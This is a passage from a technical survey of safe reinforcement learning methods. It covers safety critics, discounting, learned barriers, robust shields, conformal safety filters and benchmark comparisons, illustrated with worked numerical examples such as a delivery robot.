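All of these scores are correct, but with a threshold of 0.03 the first two critics permit the detour and the third blocks it. The critics also rank actions differently. In the corridor, the safest policy's critic rates "return" as safer, because the robot can then wait at the dock forever. The random policy's critic rates "proceed" as safer, because a robot acting randomly may take the shortcut once it is back at the dock.

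Srinivasan and colleagues want the critic to predict the risk of the masked policy, the one that acts. If the training data came from all earlier policies, including an unsafe one from the start of training, the critic would overestimate the risk of cautious actions because unsafe actions often followed them in that data. Recovery RL likewise trains its critic on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies.

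This choice has an advantage over the threshold shield, which assumes the safest continuation. In the earlier example with two optional gambles and a compulsory one, each with a 0.1 risk, a shield with a limit of 0.2 permitted all three, for a total risk of 0.271. An exact critic for the policy that acts includes the risk of the second gamble when it scores the first, so it gives the first a score of 0.271 and blocks it. The agent then fails with probability 0.19. But the policy keeps changing during training, so the critic's estimates lag behind it.

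Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the moving target by training a critic on a random exploring policy, freezing it, and then training a recovery policy to minimise its scores. In a simulated navigation task, using this critic led to more reward and less cost than using the distance to the nearest obstacle, which in turn did better on both measures than using the recovery policy's own critic.

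Wang and colleagues say the first result arises because distance doesn't account for the robot's next action. In their plots, the random policy's scores fell off evenly around an obstacle, but the recovery policy's did not. A likely reason is that a skilled recovery policy rarely crashes, so its critic gives little warning to a task policy that behaves differently. The evidence comes from one task with one obstacle layout, so it doesn't establish that random exploration is best in general. In a task where a random agent fails within seconds wherever it starts, its critic would label almost everything dangerous.

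They also found that a robot could get stuck at the edge of the danger zone, where the task policy moved it forward and the recovery policy moved it back. They added a reward for agreeing with the recovery policy in risky states. When they tested the task policies without intervention, the average cost was 4.3 or 5.8, depending on the form of the extra reward, compared with 8.0 without it and 15.8 for an agent trained with no safety measures. The task reward hardly changed. However, the extra reward alone was not enough to keep the robot safe during training.

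### Distant hazards

Critics usually have a discount factor below 1, which makes them underestimate the probability of late failures. Suppose an action leads to a 50% chance of failure 50 steps later. With γ = 0.95, its score is 0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.038, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the action is allowed. Even an action that is certain to lead to failure is allowed if the failure is at least 59 steps away.

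As the agent approaches the hazard, the score rises, and it exceeds 0.05 when 44 steps remain. This delay does no harm if the agent can still turn back then, but the warning comes too late if the agent committed itself with 50 steps remaining, like the car that could no longer stop before the wall. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would block this action, but it would also block an action with an immediate risk of 4% and still permit the same hazard at 60 steps. With γ = 0.99, the score at 50 steps is 0.30, which is much closer to 0.5 but still below it.

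Discounting lowers estimates of the probability of failure, which makes the agent less cautious. Pan and colleagues showed that it also lowers estimates of the probability of success, but that error is on the cautious side.

*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) drops the discount. Its critic is 1 if failure is unavoidable after an action and 0 if the agent can still avoid it forever, assuming deterministic dynamics. The critic's Bellman equation has many solutions, but the paper proves that all except one describe a set of states in which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The exception labels every state unsafe, as the Hopper network of Fontanari and colleagues did when it had failures but no target. To avoid this, Castellano and colleagues supply some states that they know to be safe. The proof applies to functions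 that satisfy the equation everywhere, but the algorithm can check it only on the transitions it has collected. In preliminary tests on a simulated pendulum, the binary critic outperformed a discounted critic based on margins.

### Why the training data must contain failures

A binary signal is 0 until something goes wrong, so an agent without prior data learns nothing about danger before its first failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that zero failures are impossible in this setting. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a practice environment instead, and Thananjeyan and colleagues use failures from a recorded dataset. In the block-lifting task, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, but performance was significantly worse with fewer. A margin function can give a warning before any failure, but someone has to supply it.

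Estimating small risks takes a lot of data. If the delivery robot proceeds from the corridor 50 times, there is a 36% chance that it never falls, in which case a critic trained on those runs would learn a risk of 0. The problem can return late in training, because a good policy produces few failures and a network that trains mostly on safe transitions may forget the dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) therefore stores unsafe transitions separately and includes a fixed share of them in every training batch.

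### Why agents find underestimated risks

Even if a critic's errors average zero, an agent that chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to underestimate risk. Suppose two actions each have a risk of 0.1, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.04 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.06 three times in four and 0.14 otherwise, so it averages 0.08. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.06. Temporal-difference learning then propagates this error to earlier states.

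Maximising reward adds a second selection effect. Suppose 20 high-reward actions each have a true risk of 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, and each action independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly scored below the threshold. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes, and the agent takes it because it has a higher reward than the safe actions. The agent can correct this error, but it may have to fail first. If a safe action is wrongly scored above the threshold, the agent never tries it, so the error can persist.

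*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on learning from recorded data, explains why errors in a critic's estimates matter more for costs than for rewards. The algorithm compares the cost critic's output with a fixed limit, so the values themselves must be accurate, whereas a reward critic only needs to rank the actions correctly to lead to the right choice.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimates of constrained policy optimisation and of a Lagrangian method with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both methods consistently and substantially underestimated the cost in several environments. To correct this, their algorithm stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this extra cost to keep the estimate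 close to the observed cost.

On four simulated running tasks, this kept the average cost below the limit of 25 throughout training and earned at least as much reward as other methods that met the limit. Gao and colleagues also tried adding the same constant to every estimate, which does not help the agent tell dangerous states from harmless ones. The constant reduced the reward, and a value of 5 led to more violations than a value of 3.

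### Learning a barrier from damage signals

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, avoid estimating probabilities. Their barrier function B(s, a) is 0 if some policy can avoid all damage after action a, and minus infinity if every policy has some chance of damage. It starts at 0 everywhere. After each transition with damage signal d, the algorithm updates it:

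B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′)

If d = 1, the logarithm is minus infinity, so one instance of damage permanently rules out the action. The algorithm also rules out an action once it has led to a state with no permitted actions. It never rules out a safe action, because a safe action never causes damage or leads to such a state.

For the delivery robot, the barrier has to rule out the shortcut and "proceed". If the algorithm tries all remaining state-action pairs equally often, ruling out both takes an average of about 215 tries and exactly two falls. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of tries is finite in general. Their bound grows with the number of state-action pairs and the delay before damage shows, and it also grows as the smallest transition probability shrinks.

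The proof requires a finite MDP in which every non-zero transition probability is at least some positive minimum. The algorithm does not need to know this minimum, but it must be able to try any action in any state on demand. A simulator allows this, but a real robot usually does not. A table of ruled-out actions is of little use in continuous state spaces, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. The barrier acts like a strict shield once the search is complete, but until then it permits every danger the agent has not yet encountered, which makes it the opposite of a conservative critic.

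One failure is enough to rule out an action when no risk is allowed, but more are needed when some risk is acceptable. For one-step decisions, Castellano and colleagues give a statistical test that discards actions whose risk of failure is above a chosen limit. Suppose the test must discard any action with a risk above 0.05, and may wrongly discard an action with a risk of 0.02 or less at most 1% of the time. By their bound, detecting an action just over the limit takes at most about 284 tries on average, including about 14 failures.

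### Pessimistic ensembles and short horizons

Several recent methods train a group of critics and rely on the more pessimistic ones. In the example with errors of 0.04, a single critic underestimates a given risk half the time. If five critics make independent errors, their highest estimate is too low only once in 32 cases. Critics that learn from the same data share many errors, though, and may all fail to predict a danger that is missing from the data. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) addresses this by raising the predicted cost of actions that the data does not cover.

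*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies a pessimistic ensemble to agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history, without further training. The shield subtracts the ensemble's highest prediction of future cost from the budget that remains in the episode. If the result is negative, the shield makes the action less likely but does not forbid it. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 units has its weight multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.14.

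Kwon and colleagues compared an existing agent with and without this shield. In a dark-room navigation task, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the cost from 1.66 to 0.87. For a simulated four-legged robot, the return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. In two other navigation tasks, the shield raised costs at first but lowered them after two or three episodes. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it reduced the cost by 81% but also reduced the return by 39%. They suggest that the method's predictions were least accurate there, which made the shield too cautious. They prove a bound on how far the margin can shrink in one step, but this is not a guarantee for the whole episode, because the shield can still choose actions that exceed the cost limit.

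Ju and colleagues train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for only the next H steps, using recorded runs that show whether it did. A failure at any step in that window counts fully, but training gives less weight to examples where the failure comes late. The algorithm averages the lowest safety predictions from an ensemble and changes the robot's action as little as possible to keep the predicted safety from dropping too fast.

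In simulation, the method had higher success rates than standard training and another learned safety filter, both with random pushes and with noise in the robot's actions. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best results of those tested. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became too cautious on unfamiliar terrain. Half a second may be enough to prevent a stumble, but the car in the earlier example needs four seconds to stop, so a critic with this horizon would rate the car as safe until just before the crash. The filter also makes smaller corrections when the members of the ensemble disagree. This design is debatable because disagreement is often a sign that the robot is in unfamiliar territory.

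### Thresholded critics and model-based shields

Critics with a threshold and shields both replace actions that look too dangerous, but they differ in where their information comes from:

| | Model-based shield | Critic with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | all transitions that matter for safety, and their probabilities if the shield permits some risk | a signal that detects failures, and often a practice environment or recorded failures |
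| Risk during training | none beyond the specified limit, if the model is correct and the shield enforces the limit | failures while the critic is inaccurate, and again when the agent reaches unfamiliar states |
| What the proofs cover | any agent, however badly trained, within the model | agents whose critic is exact, or whose errors stay within stated bounds |

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a critic can handle inputs such as camera images, for which the dynamics and constraints are often impossible to specify exactly. This is a strong reason to use a critic when no usable model exists. When a small model describes the danger, as with the water tank, a shield prevents failures that a critic would need as training data.

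If a shield's designer overlooks a slippery step, the shield keeps permitting it, but an engineer who inspects the model can find the omission before the robot moves. A critic can learn about the step without anyone's help, but usually only after the robot has slipped on it.

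## Safety guarantees when the model is unknown

A critic usually learns about danger from failures, and without prior knowledge no algorithm can guarantee that its first step is safe. Suppose a robot has two identical buttons. One opens the door to the target and the other drops the robot down the stairs. If the robot presses the left button with probability x and the right button otherwise, its risk is x when the left button is dangerous and 1 − x when the right one is. At least one of these risks is 0.5 or more, so no rule for the first press keeps the risk below 0.5 in both cases. The robot can be guaranteed safe from the first step only if it has information that rules out one of the cases.

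*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) allows an agent to earn little reward while it learns, but requires it to be safe in every episode. The paper's theory assumes a known bound on the complexity of the unknown dynamics. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that an agent can't explore safely just by halting right before an unsafe state, because by then it may be too late to avoid that state.

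*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows some violation during an initial estimation phase but bounds the total, and proves that, with high probability, no later policy breaks the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, under several assumptions, all exploration policies over T iterations stay within their constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ. With δ = 0.0001 and 1,000 iterations, this lower bound is 0.9.

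The methods below differ mainly in what they require instead of a full model.

### A known border around the forbidden set

In *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023) estimate the safety function of a policy that may be dangerous. The designer has to know a proxy set, a set of states that every run must visit before it can enter the forbidden set. If builders close the shortcut, the corridor is a proxy set for the delivery robot, because the robot can fall only from there. The designer also needs a safe baseline for the proxy set, a rule for choosing actions there that keeps the safety function at or below p.

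While learning, the agent follows the baseline in the proxy set and the policy under test everywhere else. A run that starts outside the proxy set can fail only after entering it, so its risk is at most the highest risk from any proxy state. If the proxy states are p-safe, all other states are too.

The data in the proxy set now come from the baseline, not from the policy under test. Mazumdar and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each temporal-difference update by how much more often the tested policy π would have chosen the action than the baseline π_S:

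f(s) ← f(s) + α · π(a | s) / π_S(a | s) · [ c + f(s′) − f(s) ]

Here c is 1 if the agent has just entered the forbidden set and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the tested policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, while the baseline chooses the safer one with probability 0.96. An update has a weight of about 0.52 after the safer action and 12.5 after the riskier one. The baseline must occasionally take the riskier action, or the agent would collect no data about it.

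The example has 12 states and a limit of p = 0.1. The tested policy's true safety function is between 0.3 and 0.79, above the limit. After ten million episodes, the estimates were within about 0.006 of the true values in all eight states where a run can start. The policy that collected the data had a true risk below 0.09 from each of those states.

"Without safety violation" in the paper's title means that this risk stayed within the limit. The data-collecting policy still enters the forbidden set in about 6.4% of episodes, averaged over the starting states, or about 640,000 failures in ten million episodes. The estimates converge to the true values if every run ends and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, but Mazumdar and colleagues don't prove how many episodes are enough.

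Knowing a safe baseline is also a stronger assumption than it seems, because the risk from a proxy state depends on what happens after the agent leaves the set. If the baseline causes a fall on 1% of visits to the corridor, the total risk is 1% for one visit but about 9.6% for ten. The designer therefore has to know that the baseline is safe when combined with a policy that nobody has assessed yet.

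### Known safe actions and a bound on the length of a run

Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, construct the baseline instead of assuming it, then learn a policy that maximises reward while keeping its safety function at or below p. Their method requires an upper bound T on the number of steps in any run, and one action in each state, or at least in each proxy state, that never leads directly into the forbidden set.

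The baseline takes this safe action with probability at least 1 − p/T. Each step then carries a risk of at most p/T, and there are at most T steps, so the total risk is at most p. With p = 0.05 and T = 10, the agent takes the safe action with probability at least 0.995. Every run must end within T steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover agents that can stall. The delivery robot could wait at the dock forever, so it would need a timer that ends each run.

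Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its past steps and solves a linear program over action counts, like the one for limits on expected cost. Since the estimates may be wrong, the program adds 3ε to each action's estimated direct risk, where ε bounds the estimation error for that action. One ε covers an underestimate of the direct risk, and the other two cover errors about where else the action leads. The program also adds ε to the action's reward to encourage exploration. If no policy meets the tightened limit, the agent uses the baseline for that episode. As data accumulate, ε shrinks and the solution approaches the best safe policy.

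With probability at least 1 − 2w, every policy the program produces over the planned episodes is within the limit, where the designer chooses w. Mazumdar and colleagues used w = 0.01, which gives a probability of at least 98%. The remaining chance, at most 2%, is that the data are misleading somewhere, and it is in addition to the permitted risk p.

The algorithm was tested on a problem with five states and a risk limit of 0.5. The agent moves from the start to one of two states, each of which has a tempting action with a 0.8 risk of harm. The best safe policy has a risk of exactly 0.5. The baseline is more cautious because its formula allows for the worst outcome at each of five steps. It takes the safe action with probability 0.9, and its true risk is only about 0.09. In simulation, the risk stayed below the limit in every episode while the shortfall in reward shrank. The shortfall was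 smaller when the agent knew the proxy set, since it could then act freely at the start.

The safety margin is very wide at first. If the designer plans 10,000 episodes for this problem, the margin 3ε for an action that always leads to the same state is about 1.2 after 1,000 tries and 0.12 after 10,000. When the margin is above 1, no policy can meet a limit on a probability, so the agent has to rely on the baseline for a long time even in this small problem.

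### Confidence intervals instead of exact probabilities

When the model is known, a shield can allow a bounded risk by making the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models with uncertain transition probabilities. The method first samples every action in every state many times in a simulator and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. In the experiments, the probability that all the intervals contain the true values is at least 0.95.

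The shield then permits a choice only if the average of the new budgets, under the worst-case probabilities in these intervals, is at most the current budget.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.05 and its designer knows that only the shortcut and "proceed" can cause a fall. In the trials, 10% of shortcuts and 2% of attempts to proceed end in a fall, which matches the true risks. With a separate 95% interval for each action, the shield permits the following:

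| Trials of each action | Upper limit for "proceed" | Upper limit for the shortcut | Highest permitted probability of the shortcut, with the detour and "proceed" otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.176 | this policy is never permitted |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.120 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.375 |

After 100 trials, the robot can't attempt a delivery in every run, because even "proceed" might have a risk above 0.05. After 1,000 trials it can, and its true risk is at most about 0.037. The shield becomes less restrictive as the intervals narrow.

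Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is "sound and optimal". Soundness means that every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, these policies are also safe in the real environment, during and after training.

Optimal means that for every policy that is safe under all probabilities in the intervals, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward, apart from a small error. The error is zero if the shield uses the exact worst-case risk of each state instead of an upper bound on it. Because this guarantee only covers policies that are safe across the intervals, the shield can reject a policy that is safe under the true probabilities. For example, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability 0.375 is safe under the true probabilities, but the shield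 still rejects its policy after 1,000 trials.

Another theorem bounds the reward lost to uncertainty, compared with the best safe policy in the true environment. Without discounting, the bound depends on the expected length of a run. The general formula for this length gives 10¹¹ steps for a model with ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1. The loss therefore disappears with enough data, but the theorem is little help in estimating how much data a designer needs.

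Sampling also can't prove that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 uneventful waits at the dock, a 95% interval still includes a 0.0037 chance of a fall at each step, and with that chance a robot that waits forever would eventually fall with probability 1. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If this minimum is 0.01, the 1,000 waits rule out a fall at 95% confidence. But if the designer overestimates the minimum, a rare danger can go unnoticed, as it can when a hand-written model omits it.

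The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. A comparison shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the safety requirement with small and moderate samples, although the agent frequently earned a high reward. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the researchers could construct them. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, small samples left the probability intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the exact model.

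Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes for each of three training seeds. A policy with a 0.05 risk of failure per episode has about a 10% chance of completing all 45 safely, so the main evidence for safety is the proof. The method also needs many samples. The safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins but still has 4,624 states, so sampling a single action 20,000 times in every state would take more than 90 million simulated steps.

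Robust shielding addresses the dilemma by learning about failures from a simulator or from earlier runs of the real system. A robot, for example, can fall thousands of times in a simulator so that it doesn't have to learn about falls on real stairs. The safety guarantee carries over to the real robot only if the simulator's probabilities are right wherever they affect safety. Data from earlier runs don't depend on the simulator's accuracy, but any failures they contain happened on the real system.

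### A critic with a bounded error

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, require neither a simulator nor a safe baseline. Their algorithm, ProSh, builds a shield from a critic that estimates the lowest expected discounted cost achievable after each action. The state again includes a risk budget, which here is the expected cost that the agent may still incur. At each step:

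1. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action.
2. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action.
3. If the discounted average of the budgets exceeds the current budget, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. If even that action is too costly, the shield takes it with certainty.
4. After the step, the new budget is the chosen action's budget, plus the critic's estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the action.

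The last rule gives an agent a larger budget if it lands in an unexpectedly dangerous state and a smaller one if the state is unexpectedly safe.

With an exact critic, the accounts balance. The cost of the step and the average new budget add up to the action's budget, so the expected total cost never exceeds the initial budget. Let Δ be the critic's largest error for any state and action. The critic can then misjudge both the action and the next state by up to Δ, so each step can add up to 2Δ of unplanned cost. Costs t steps ahead count γᵗ, which gives

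expected cost ≤ initial budget + 2Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = initial budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The detailed proof also divides the initial budget by γ, which makes a difference of about 1% when γ is 0.99.

With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 2. For a robot with a cost limit of 10 for scuffed paint, the guaranteed maximum is about 12, which its owner can probably tolerate. If the only cost is 1 for a fall and the limit is 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the discounted probability of a fall is at most about 2.05, which is true of any policy. To reduce the extra term to 0.01, the critic's largest error would have to be at most 0.00005.

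Since Δ covers every state and action, including those the agent has never tried, nobody can calculate it from the training data. It may also be large early in training, when protection matters most. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with sufficient exploration. But sufficient exploration includes trying dangerous actions.

Random exploration adds another term to the bound. If the agent acts at random in 1% of steps and each step costs at most 1, this term is about 50 for γ = 0.99, half of the highest possible total cost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest subtracting it from the initial budget, but with a limit of 10 the result would be negative. The practical algorithm still mostly kept its average cost below the limit in six simulated tasks.

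ProSh's proof of optimality covers only deterministic environments. In a random environment, an agent may earn more reward by saving its budget for one outcome, but ProSh's rule for setting new budgets prevents this. Suppose jumping earns a reward only in the left corridor of the hall with two doors, where the limit was 0.5. With a known model, the robot could reserve its whole budget for the left corridor and always jump there. ProSh gives it a budget of 0.5 in either corridor, so it can jump in the left one only half the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn which next states should get more of the budget.

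### Thresholds that respond to prediction errors

All the methods so far restrict the agent's choices using a guarantee worked out in advance. Another option is to measure the errors in a learned safety value while the agent runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a safety filter, which switches from the task policy to a backup policy when a learned worst-case value is too low. A fixed threshold for switching is unreliable if the value is less accurate in some situations than in others.

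The ACoFi method uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns past prediction errors into a margin for the next prediction. After each step, the filter compares the predicted safety value with a value updated with the new observation. It records how much too high the prediction was and sets the margin q above most of the recorded errors. The task policy stays in control only if its predicted safety value is high enough after subtracting q.

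Ordinary conformal inference requires past and future data to be interchangeable, which isn't true of successive moments in a drive. The adaptive version therefore adjusts the permitted error rate αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, λ is the learning rate, and errₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With the values that Huriot and colleagues used for a simulated car, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. A lower αₜ means a wider margin. The two changes balance when one step in five is an error, and the error rate converges to this target for any data. After 1,000 steps, the error rate is provably within 0.017 of 0.2.

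This guarantee limits how often the learned value is lower than predicted, not how often the car crashes. It also permits errors on a fifth of all steps, and one error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Huriot and colleagues therefore call it a soft guarantee.

They tested the filter on the simulated car, which navigates by images and was trained at constant speed. In some tests, they varied its speed or steering at random. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600. A violation is a step on which the learned safety value was at or below the threshold.

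| Test | Violations, fixed threshold | Violations, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

In a harder navigation task, violations fell from 140 per 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. The car reached about one goal per run with either filter, compared with six without a filter. In both tasks, violations are counted using the same learned value that controls the filter, so the results don't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

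### When the learned model predicts wrongly

Safety filters for robots with cameras often learn their safety value inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation in compressed form. If the world model is wrong, the safety value is likely to be wrong too. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that ACoFi can miss such errors because it compares a learned value with an update that relies on the same value function, so the two can match even when both are wrong.

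In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe, a filter that becomes cautious when an ensemble of world models disagrees, also failed. The models all made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed low.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the compressed state the world model predicted and the one the robot infers from its next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances into a radius. The filter then searches all compressed states within this radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. A cap on the radius, set from recorded runs, keeps the search away from states that make no physical sense. In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply,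 and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested four filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recorded movements in each of three conditions. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but ACoFi and a filter with a fixed threshold prevented few. When the world model received outdated camera images, the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the new filter.

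Replayed movements can't show whether a robot finishes its task after the filter intervenes. In a simulation where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the new filter had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions. After the researchers introduced errors into the world model, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter, but it often stopped the arm from finishing. The arm completed the task most often with the new filter.

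The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the error stays within the radius on about 70% of steps in a long run, with probability at least 0.95. With the settings for the real arm, it stays within the radius on 55% of steps, with probability at least 0.75. The theorem applies only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, and they may not once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

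The filter also reacts only after a prediction has failed. A car moving at constant speed on a wet road behaves as a dry-road model predicts. The error appears only when the driver brakes and the car slows less than predicted, and by then the wall may be too close for the car to stop.

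## Experiments comparing shields, cost limits and learned safety values

No theorem ranks a shield with an exact model against a critic that learns from failures, because the two rely on different prior information, but experiments can run both on the same task. Heck and colleagues compared shields only with each other, and most studies that compare different families of methods come from researchers testing their own method.

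### Three ways to enforce the same safe set

An older benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022), compared three kinds of shield that differed only in how they used the same safety knowledge. This knowledge was a computed set of states that a controller can always stay in, as long as disturbances remain within assumed bounds. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a backup controller's action. Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Masking is a pre-shield, which offers the agent only safe actions.

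The experiments covered two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Every shielded agent stayed safe throughout training, while the unshielded agents kept violating the safety requirement even after they had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened the least.

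A constant penalty for each intervention improved the results further, and the penalised agents beat the unshielded average. Penalties had reduced performance on the larger grid of Alshiekh and colleagues, but a quadrotor should hover in the middle of its safe set, so a penalty that keeps it away from the edge probably does not reduce performance.

In the benchmark, learning from the executed action after an intervention helped with projection but hurt with replacement. A replacement can be an action that the policy would hardly ever choose, and PPO in particular is designed for data from its own policy.

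Projection also had practical problems. It moves the action to the edge of the safe set, so a few bad proposals in a row leave the machine little room, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem with no solution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes another weakness, action aliasing. Many unsafe actions project to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell a slightly wrong proposal from a very wrong one.

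All three shields were given the dynamics, and the only baselines were ordinary learners with no safety method. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about how to build a shield, but it doesn't compare shields with cost limits or critics.

### ProSh against methods that limit average cost

ProSh's bound on expected cost depends on its critic's largest error. The method needs no model, so it can be compared more fairly with cost-limited learners. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran it on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robots with cost signals. In two tasks, a robot has to run or hop as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. In the others, a simple point robot or a two-wheeled car has to circle inside a boundary or reach a goal without touching hazards. The cost limit was 5 for the two goal tasks and 10 for the other four.

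The comparison methods were CPO, FOCOPS, PPO-Sauté, TD3-Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian. CPO and FOCOPS both restrict how far each update can change the policy. PPO-Sauté is the version of Sauté RL built on PPO. TD3-Lagrangian uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, while PID-Lagrangian also accounts for accumulated violations and whether they are growing. Each method ran with three seeds and the default settings of a standard software library.

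| Task | ProSh's cost | Reward compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | always below the limit | higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté, similar to PID-Lagrangian |
| Hopper, speed limit | always below the limit | PPO-Sauté was also safe and earned the most |
| Point robot, circle | below the limit after a few steps | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Sauté |
| Car, circle | below the limit after a few steps | very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Sauté |
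| Point robot, goal | below the limit on average | lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car, goal | below the limit on average, above it with one standard deviation added | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit at some point in every task, and TD3-Lagrangian was unsafe in all six. On the goal tasks, ProSh traded reward for lower cost. PPO-Sauté was the only method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues class as safe on the point robot's goal task, but it earned almost no reward there.

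"Safe" here refers to average cost, which can be low even if a few episodes have very high costs. The results are learning curves without exact figures, and with three seeds the small differences in reward may well be noise.

### Scoring a whole manoeuvre

A shield that checks only the next step may let a car accelerate towards a green light and then be unable to stop when the light turns red. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) instead scores whole options, which are routines of several actions, such as driving to the next intersection. The designer supplies the options and logical rules that give the probability that a single action is safe.

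The safety of an option is the probability that every step of it is safe. A critic learns this from observed transitions, with the training target

P(safe | s, a) × [β + (1 − β) Q(s′, o)]

where Q(s′, o) is the critic's current score for continuing option o from the next state s′, and β is the probability that the option ends there. If every option ends within a fixed number of steps, the equation has exactly one solution, so the critic needs no discount factor. The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's score and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

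This reweighting changes the probabilities only slightly when all the risks are small. Suppose the delivery robot treats its two routes as options, with scores of 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.98 for the detour, and chooses each half the time. The shield changes the probabilities to 0.479 and 0.521, which lowers the risk of a fall only from 0.06 to 0.058. But an option with a score near 0 is almost never chosen after reweighting.

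The test environment, LogiCity, is a simulated city on a grid. It suits such a shield because its dangerous streets are completely blocked. The agent has to reach a goal, and in half of the episodes pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The larger map also has a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous action with probability 0.3 whatever it chooses, so it has to brake early. A violation means entering a cell occupied by a pedestrian or inside the military zone. Ascari and colleagues ran each method for 500,000 steps with ten seeds and counted violations throughout training.

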